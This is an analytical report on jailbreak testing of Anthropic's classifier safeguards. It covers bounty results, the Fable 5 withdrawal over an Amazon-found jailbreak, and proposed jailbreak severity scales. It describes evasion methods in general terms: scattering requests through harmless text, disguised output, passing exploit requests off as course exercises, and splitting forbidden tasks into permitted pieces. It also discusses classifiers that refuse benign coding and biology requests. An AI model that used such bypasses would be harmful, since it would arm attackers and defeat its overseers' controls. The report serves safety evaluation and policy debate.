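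Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a private bounty. They invited 405 people to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about 183 took an active part. Another language model scored the answers, and an answer passed if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The top prize was $15,000. The team estimated that the total effort was 4,720 hours on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

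None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When the team required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports combined. Many of the high scores came from exploiting the grader. Some participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that let text through after a classifier had flagged it. The team didn't count it as a failure of the classifiers, though a real attacker could have used it.

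The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons that needed less computation. Compared with the unprotected model, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. With rules for all four kinds of weapon, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

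Anthropic ran a public jailbreaking demonstration about chemical weapons in February 2025 and reported the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline universal jailbreak, and two had used methods too specific to count as universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

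The post reports about 3,700 hours of effort from 339 participants. Four succeeded, but the 339 includes only people who got past the first question, according to the safeguards report, so four in 339 isn't the success rate among everyone who tried. The four successful participants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Dividing the total hours by the four successes gives 925 hours per success, and counting only the one clear universal jailbreak gives 3,700. A developer could quote any of these figures as the effort needed to break the system.

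The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. A grader told them when an answer was good enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week. But participants had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so the contest probably didn't show the best jailbreaks they could have built.

### What Anthropic knew at release

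Opus 4's safeguards used smaller classifiers than the safeguards the public had attacked, and aimed for fewer wrongful refusals. Anthropic acknowledged that they might be weaker, so it ran further automated tests, all with fixed rather than adaptive attacks. The release candidate blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had worked in an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the prototype.

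Red teamers had also found several jailbreaks that worked on the new safeguards. Anthropic wrote that most badly degraded the model's answers and that it had effective remedies for all of them, but it didn't say whether it had applied and retested each remedy before release.

To find out how much a working jailbreak would help, the company divided 24 people with a scientific education but no biology experience into three equal groups. They had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the others. The jailbreak group did no better than the search group, even though it was given an extra day to make up for technical problems.

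This trial is some of the most useful evidence in the report because it measures the capability gain directly. But with eight people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it covered only one jailbreak. Others may reduce the model's capability less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up paper, tested two attacks on Opus 4 with difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other.

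### Repair after release

Anthropic expected to fix most jailbreaks within one to ten days, and to need weeks or months for any that exposed a fundamental weakness. Its quick method is to have a language model write many variations on a reported jailbreak, then train a new classifier on them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty, training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and checking took an hour or two, though deployment could add days. The new classifier also blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Both halves came from the same contest, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a new attacker's would.

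On this basis, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is the closest thing in the report to a numerical limit on residual risk, and Anthropic didn't show how it reached the figure. If Anthropic fixes each jailbreak before the next appears, the share of time that one is available is roughly the repair time divided by the interval between new jailbreaks. If repairs take three days, one day in ten corresponds to one new public jailbreak every 30 days.

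A 100-day project would then include ten days on which the attacker could ask anything, and an attacker could ask a few dozen questions in an afternoon. Anthropic answers that amateurs need to come back with new questions as their work goes wrong. That is plausible, but the safety of the arrangement depends on it. The forecast also covers only public jailbreaks. Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to find or buy a private one well before bounty hunters found it.

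If the threats or the safeguards changed in a way that could seriously weaken the argument, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and act within 30 days.

### The classifiers of January 2026

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text, or have the model answer in disguised language that looked innocent to a classifier reading only the reply. The team replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. The final version first screens every conversation with a probe, a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little computing, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

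The researchers ran bounties on four systems. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Answered all eight | Traffic refused | Added computing (original = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
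| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes the result as zero universal jailbreaks. That is true only if a universal jailbreak has to answer all eight questions. The one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, must have answered six or seven. Cunningham and colleagues themselves define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, so this one would count. Six out of eight would also meet the 75% threshold on FAR.AI's leaderboard, although answers there are graded differently.

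Nobody in the bounty for the two-stage version answered all eight questions, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks with a lot of effort and automated tools. A clean bounty result for the final version therefore doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks.

The final version's lower rate is also weak evidence of improvement. If it were no stronger than the original design, one would expect 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and, assuming independent attempts, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%. The researchers had replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

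The reductions in refusals and computing are much better established. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the final version refused about one request in 2,000 (0.05%) and used 3.5% as much computing power as the original design. The new design accounts for only part of the fall in refusals from 0.38%, since the original design refused only 0.073% when the team rebuilt it. Averages over all traffic also hide differences between subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student will notice the classifiers more than someone drafting emails.

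### Expert hours as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed models released six months apart and finds that the institute's own experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one. According to Davies, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

A figure in hours applies only to the subject and attackers tested. Davies reports about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so a developer shouldn't use the biological figure to reassure people about other harms. The Institute measures whether the model complies, and cautions that this doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. The Institute's seven-hour figure and the 50-hour figure from Anthropic's challenge come from different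 people doing different tasks, so they don't show which system was stronger.

The expert hours needed to jailbreak a model can also fall after release, even if the model doesn't change. In February 2026 the Institute developed an automated method that improves an attack using only the system's responses. CNAS says such methods have made jailbreaks easier to find again. It reports that the Institute broke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours and also broke Claude Fable 5 within hours, in single exchanges. A developer that relies on expert hours needs to repeat the measurement whenever attackers get better tools.

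### How many hours are enough

There is a good argument for releasing a system that is hard and slow to break. Since the Institute has broken everything it has tested, a rule requiring unbreakable safeguards would stop every release, including models with large benefits. The attackers Anthropic worries about most are amateurs, and few amateurs could do what four skilled people did in the public challenge. Each extra hour an attack takes also gives the company more chance to notice it.

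But only the first attacker has to spend those hours. People who copy a published jailbreak may still have to adapt it. In the public challenge, people who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours to answer the eighth, even with the grader's help.

The number of attackers also matters. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours of collective effort, a crowd like February's will find one in a week, while a handful of hobbyists may need years. Anthropic expected limited interest because its classifiers block so few subjects. Fifty hours could be enough for a system that few people attack and Anthropic repairs in a day, but far too few for a popular target that takes a month to fix. A release criterion based on hours would also need to specify the repair time and the expected number of attackers.

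Anthropic made this judgement itself in May 2025, having written the policy, chosen how to interpret it and assessed the evidence. The deployment standard had seven criteria, covering threat models, layered defences, red teaming, rapid repair, monitoring, trusted users and third-party hosting. None set a number of hours or required outside approval.

### The policy since 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. It explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that their risks are low, although those tests don't show that the risks are high either. In such cases it had added safeguards as a precaution, as it did for Opus 4, but it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for action across the industry.

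The main chapters of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, cover recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and governance. The AI Safety Levels, which governed how Anthropic released Opus 4, have moved to an appendix. Safeguards must now hold up as part of a broader argument about risk, which Anthropic sets out in the Risk Reports. It publishes these reports with some redactions and aims to have credible, independent outsiders review them.

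Outside review could correct the main weakness of the 2025 decision if the reviewers can see Anthropic's private threat models and challenge the company's reading of its own standard. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi is sceptical that the policy constrains Anthropic. He describes its basic principle as flexibility backed by a "strong argument", and points out that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so the policy rests on trust in the company.

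## Claude Fable 5, withdrawn over a narrow jailbreak

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it didn't count narrow jailbreaks as a reason to withhold a model. It took the same position when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted the model because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow, and the company withdrew it for all customers until 1 July.

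The government was worried about hacking. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test on known flaws in Firefox, with some of the browser's protections removed. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model on general sale, did so in 8.8%.

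Only the safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. The cyber classifiers follow Anthropic's two-stage design of January 2026, and when they block a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 gave hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 already did, which is true only as long as the safeguards work.

### What testers found before launch

Anthropic based most of the testing on a set of hacking tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Older Claude models could usually do these tasks, so if testers failed, it was probably because of the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

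| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Jailbreak for single questions, partial success on longer tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
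| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five on another | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), cites more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing that produced no universal jailbreak. According to the system card, contestants spent roughly that long attacking Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. They had no direct programming access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

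Anthropic's automated attacker, which could go back and try again, completed 57% of the tasks against Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards and 5% against Fable 5. This is better evidence that the new safeguards were stronger, but Anthropic had also used automated attackers to train the classifiers, so the classifiers may have learned to resist that style of attack in particular.

The most serious result came from the UK AI Security Institute. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They couldn't reliably get it to finish a long task, and they were still trying when Anthropic released the model. The Institute cautioned that it had worked in a short window and had to adapt its methods, so the time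 it took doesn't measure how strong the safeguards were.

Anthropic and CNAS later described this result very differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. CNAS, using the system card, reported that the Institute built a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Both descriptions are accurate, but CNAS left out that the longer attacks worked only some of the time. Anthropic's statement left out the Institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic had acknowledged in its launch announcement.

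The launch announcement defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. The Institute's method didn't meet that definition because it couldn't reliably make the model carry out a whole attack. Anthropic focused on long tasks because it thinks widespread abuse depends on them. But an experienced hacker who can carry out the steps personally may need only answers to single questions.

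Anthropic had expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, so the Institute's partial success was not very surprising. The company released the model before testing was finished and relied on monitoring to catch whatever got through. To support the monitoring, it began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

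### From release to withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon gave administration officials a report on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. A Reuters source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* named Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, among the people who raised concerns. Amazon may have been responding to a request. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model.

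The two sides give different accounts of that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., demanded that the company take both models down within 90 minutes, and gave no details of the threat. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody had objected.

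David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version in a post the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he claimed that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused to do either.

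Anthropic received an export control directive, an order that restricts foreigners' access to a technology, at 5:21 p.m. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) attributes it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The directive barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. According to CNAS, the US had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

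Export controls were an odd way to deal with a jailbreak. The export-control specialist Jimmy Goodrich complained to Reuters that the order would have left American criminals free to use the model while shutting out Anthropic's own British and Canadian researchers. Anthropic withdrew the model from American users too, but only because it couldn't separate them from everyone else.

The government may also have been concerned about foreign access. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, possibly with the jailbreak that Amazon found. If so, the government had a much stronger reason to act quickly. But no evidence for the suspicion has become public, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised it when discussing the jailbreak.

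### What the jailbreak produced

Anthropic's 12 June statement described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the supposed jailbreak was literally "fix this code". Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

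Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not given access to any ability unique to Mythos.

Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 is the right way to estimate the capability gain, because Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 included a promise that it would give hackers no more help than Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 can produce everything in Amazon's report, the report doesn't show that Anthropic broke that promise. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers chose to ask for. Someone else might have got more with the same technique, and researchers who want to prove that a bypass exists have little reason to push it to its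 limit.

Anthropic was also judging its own product, with a great deal of money at stake. One outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. But Anthropic had given her the report, and neither the government nor Amazon had chosen her to review it.

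### The arguments for and against withdrawal

The government's case depended on what the model could do without its safeguards. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos. This explains why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though the UK institute had also jailbroken it.

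There is a reasonable argument for this position. On 12 June nobody outside Anthropic could be sure how far the technique would extend, and the company's assurances depended on the same safeguards that someone had just bypassed. Withdrawing a model for a few days is reversible, but a serious cyberattack may not be. An official who waited for a full analysis would have accepted an unknown risk on the public's behalf.

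Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that made a single narrow jailbreak grounds for a recall would stop essentially all new releases by leading developers. It aimed to limit what attackers could gain from narrow jailbreaks, make universal ones hard to develop, and catch attackers through monitoring. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

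The claim about all new releases goes too far if the government's rule applied only to models at the level of Mythos, as the official said. It becomes more accurate as other developers' models reach that level. A rule against any credible bypass would then be almost impossible to satisfy, and it would penalise the developers who invite the most testing, since they would have the most bypasses on record. A workable rule has to depend on what an attacker gains from a bypass.

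To support its position, the government also needed to estimate how likely a narrow bypass was to lead to a wider one. The UK institute's experience suggests that this is a real possibility, because its testers took about two days to adapt a method for single questions and get partial success on longer tasks. But Amazon's technique was an ordinary request for help with code, and it's hard to see how asking a model to fix code would lead it to write ransomware. Neither side published an estimate, and CNAS wrote on 26 June that the severity remained contested.

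### The safety margin

Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had got into what it calls the safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that its classifier blocks as a precaution. A classifier makes mistakes near the boundary between what it allows and what it blocks. If that boundary lay exactly where harm begins, a slightly disguised harmful request would get through. Anthropic therefore sets the boundary well short of that point, so a jailbreak that gets a little way past it reaches only requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

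In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing malware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are dangerous but also part of professional security testing.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws.

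Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two groups completely. They also block a large share of the low-risk dual uses, which make up much of the margin, and some benign requests.

The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit the low-risk group, but the exploit code fits less well. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic writing of exploits, because attackers sometimes build them from published vulnerabilities. The code was of little use to an attacker who could get it from Haiku 4.5. Still, the classifiers should have stopped this kind of output, so calling the whole episode a minor intrusion into the margin is somewhat generous.

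A wide margin also means blocking more harmless requests, which makes it easier to find a way past some block. To outsiders, each bypass looks like a failure of the safeguards. A company can answer that the request didn't matter, but this is more convincing if it has said beforehand which blocks matter. Anthropic warned at launch that its safeguards would catch harmless requests, but it published the detailed groups only after the model returned, when it already had an interest in which group Amazon's technique would fall into.

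For users, the margin means worse answers to ordinary questions. At launch, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some fields much more than others. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, for example. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in August. The company says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

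### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

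Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This was hard to avoid because the reported technique looks so much like that work. Programmers had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive.

The 99% figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is a regression test result. Even with that technique, a persistent attacker could expect to succeed occasionally. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If that's right, those successes hardly matter, but the protection then comes more from the content being harmless than from the classifier.

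The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree both are "extraordinarily strong". This would be valuable support, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. But the verdict is in Anthropic's words, from its announcement that the product was back on sale. It also concerns the safeguards' general strength, and Anthropic doesn't claim that CAISI considered the jailbreak minor or the withdrawal unnecessary.

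At the same time, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to notify them promptly of significant jailbreaks. It also set up a reporting programme for outside researchers, began creating a team to monitor reports around the clock, and started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared severity scale.

### The weakness behind the technique

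Sacks had said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. This condition fits poorly with officials' objection that breakable safeguards were all that stood between the public and a cyberweapon. After the patch, the same model was still behind the safeguards, and Anthropic still said it was probably impossible to make them fully resistant to jailbreaks. Blocking one technique was probably enough to make Fable 5 safe to sell only if the technique wasn't a sign of a deeper failure. The commitments on testing and monitoring address the government's worry better, because they apply to jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

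The technique works partly because a classifier learns its boundary from examples, which never cover every possible request. CNAS points out that more data can sharpen the boundary but can't make it perfect. Adding Amazon's technique to the training data fixes one part of the boundary and perhaps the area around it, but attackers can look for gaps elsewhere.

The other weakness is specific to security work. Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, and they may type exactly the same request to do so. No classifier that sees only the conversation can reliably tell them apart, however much data it is trained on. A developer can refuse both, serve both, or find out who is asking. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk dual uses until it has better ways to limit them to people it can trust.

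By the time Fable 5 returned, the team could count Amazon's technique as fixed and retested. But Anthropic had knowingly accepted the weaknesses behind it before launch, and the government in effect did the same when it lifted the controls.

In September Anthropic began letting all users search for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The model still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers more often have access only to those. Fable 5.1 therefore permits something very close to what Amazon's researchers needed a jailbreak to get in June. This supports Anthropic's view that the behaviour was never very dangerous, although the company made both judgements itself.

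Attackers' methods changed as well. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that in ten of the 11, the testers had split a forbidden task into smaller requests that its policy allows as defensive or educational. Trajectory Labs didn't get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in either model. But the testers didn't need to disguise the smaller requests, so a classifier that blocked every known jailbreak would still have let them through.

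## Two scales for rating how severe a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to grade the severity of the jailbreak that led to their dispute over Claude Fable 5. Anthropic published a draft scale within days of the model's return. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported it on 3 July and described it as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risks. The Frontier Model Forum published a similar scale in November. Both scales cover only jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking.

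Both scales are modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to grade flaws in ordinary software. According to Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?*, a CVSS score reflects a flaw's impact and how easy it is to exploit, and helps defenders decide what to deal with first. Scores run from 0 to 10. ProperSky's *What the 10 Means on a CVSS Score* divides them into low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 and above).

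*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that jailbreaks need severity ratings because nobody can eliminate them. It cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If every model can be jailbroken somehow, a developer learns little from finding a jailbreak without also knowing how severe it is.

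### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score is 4, for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, and that would have severe consequences if misused.
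- **Breadth of capability gain** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker who already has the recipe needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get the recipe. A public technique gets the full score.

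Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the user must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes 200 careful retries to produce one sophisticated exploit would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 suspected flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those three, even though the jailbreak was supposed to provide that expertise.

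The scorer starts with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four axes and converts the total to a level. Reviewers can raise this level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives some possible grounds for raising it:

- One output is bad enough to need a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
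- The developer has no fix it can apply soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when an attacker combines it with other open findings.

Bug trackers list findings one at a time, which can hide how severe they are together. The criterion about combinations corrects for this. If one jailbreak might get a model to find software flaws and another might get it to write exploits, an attacker with both has most of what an attack requires.

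### The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Frontier Model Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 has four components that closely resemble Anthropic's axes. Kumari's newspaper guide to jailbreaks, *Explained*, lists them as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two describe how bad the result could be, and the last two describe how likely somebody is to achieve it.

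Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that each component gets a score from 0 to 3 and that the final rating combines severity with likelihood. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating, so a simple, famous technique can't get a top rating if the gain is trivial, and an obscure one can't get a bottom rating if the gain is very large. On Anthropic's scale, capability gain overrides the other axes only when it is zero.

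The framework is still a draft. The Forum plans to try it on different jailbreaks and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026, so the components and the way they combine may change.

### One finding on both scales

Suppose a tester gets a model to write working exploits by presenting each request as an exercise for a training course. The trick works for exploits of four kinds of flaw in web applications, usually on the first or second try. Free tools can already find these flaws, but a specialist takes about two days to write each exploit, while the model takes ten minutes. The affected applications are mostly small firms' booking pages. The tester spent three months developing the trick and has told only the developer.

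| Component | Relevant fact | CJS score | Forum score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Two days of expert work cut to ten minutes, with moderate damage | 3 | 2 |
| Breadth or scope | Four kinds of flaw in one kind of software | 2 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization or deployment | Works on the first or second try | 4 | 3 |
| Discoverability or ease of discovery | Three months of skilled work, kept confidential | 0 | 0 |

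On Anthropic's scale, the capability gain is above zero because the free tools can't write the exploits, and scoring continues. Speeding up experts this much would justify a 4 if the consequences were severe, but attacks on booking pages probably aren't severe enough. Breadth is above 0 because the trick works on more than one vulnerability, though it doesn't help with other parts of an attack, such as hiding from security software. The trick is very easy to use. Discoverability is 0 because finding the trick took months of specialist work and a trusted reporter is keeping it secret.

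The total is 9 out of 16, assuming that all four axes run from 0 to 4 (Anthropic's text gives this maximum only for capability gain). The example has no level because Anthropic published the table that converts totals to levels as an image, with no readable text version. The level from the table is a minimum, which reviewers can raise. They could do so here if the developer found that it couldn't block the trick without refusing every student's homework requests, because no fix would be available soon.

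Under the Forum's framework, the finding gives a fairly large capability gain, is narrow in scope, and is very easy to deploy but very hard to discover. The difficulty of discovery makes an attack less likely, but capability gain sets a floor that limits how far this can lower the rating. Kumari's account doesn't include the rule for turning component scores into a rating, so this half of the example also has no final rating.

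Another scorer could reasonably give 4 for capability gain, because one booking company serves thousands of hotels, and 3 for breadth, which would bring the CJS total to 11 from the same facts. With the scale, two people can at least see where they disagree, which Anthropic and the government were unable to do in June.

If the tester's notes leaked, discoverability would rise from 0 to 4 and the total from 9 to 13, with no change to the model. Anthropic's wording on this axis is unclear for some cases. A technique scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. A technique found in an afternoon but kept confidential by its finder could get either score. The full score seems safer, since someone else could find the technique just as quickly.

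### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great deal of software uses to log its activity. Dark Reading reported that the flaw got a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show that capability gain depends on the date.

In two of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find Log4Shell. The jailbreak is severe because, by assumption, no other tool could have found the vulnerability then. In a third example, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same result. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model's behaviour is essentially the same in all three examples, and only the baseline, the set of tools an attacker already has, differs.

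The jailbreak scores zero because it gives the attacker nothing that a free scanner wouldn't. The flaw itself, Log4Shell, keeps its CVSS score of 10.0, and a server that nobody has updated since 2021 is as easy to attack as it ever was. The rule against lowering a level applies only within one assessment, so a new assessment with a new baseline can give a lower result.

A jailbreak's severity rating can therefore drop to zero without anyone fixing the jailbreak. A developer could leave a high-severity finding open, wait for other companies' models to catch up, and then reclassify it as informational, even though the jailbreak would still work.

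The more serious objection is that risk could build up over many releases without any single finding being rated high. Suppose each new generation of models, when jailbroken, cuts the time an attacker needs by 20% compared with the tools already available, and that this counts as a low gain. After ten generations, a job that took 100 hours would take about 11 (100 × 0.8¹⁰). Attackers would be about nine times as fast, although every finding had been rated low. Developers would also have raised the baseline with each release, because each model would become one of the existing tools against which the next was compared. Ferreira reports that the Forum's baseline moves as well, so its framework has the same problem.

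The usual reply is that a developer controls only what its own model adds. Withholding help that any scanner already provides would inconvenience defenders and barely slow attackers. Defenders also get the new tools, and Log4Shell is much less dangerous now than in 2021 partly because so many tools detect it.

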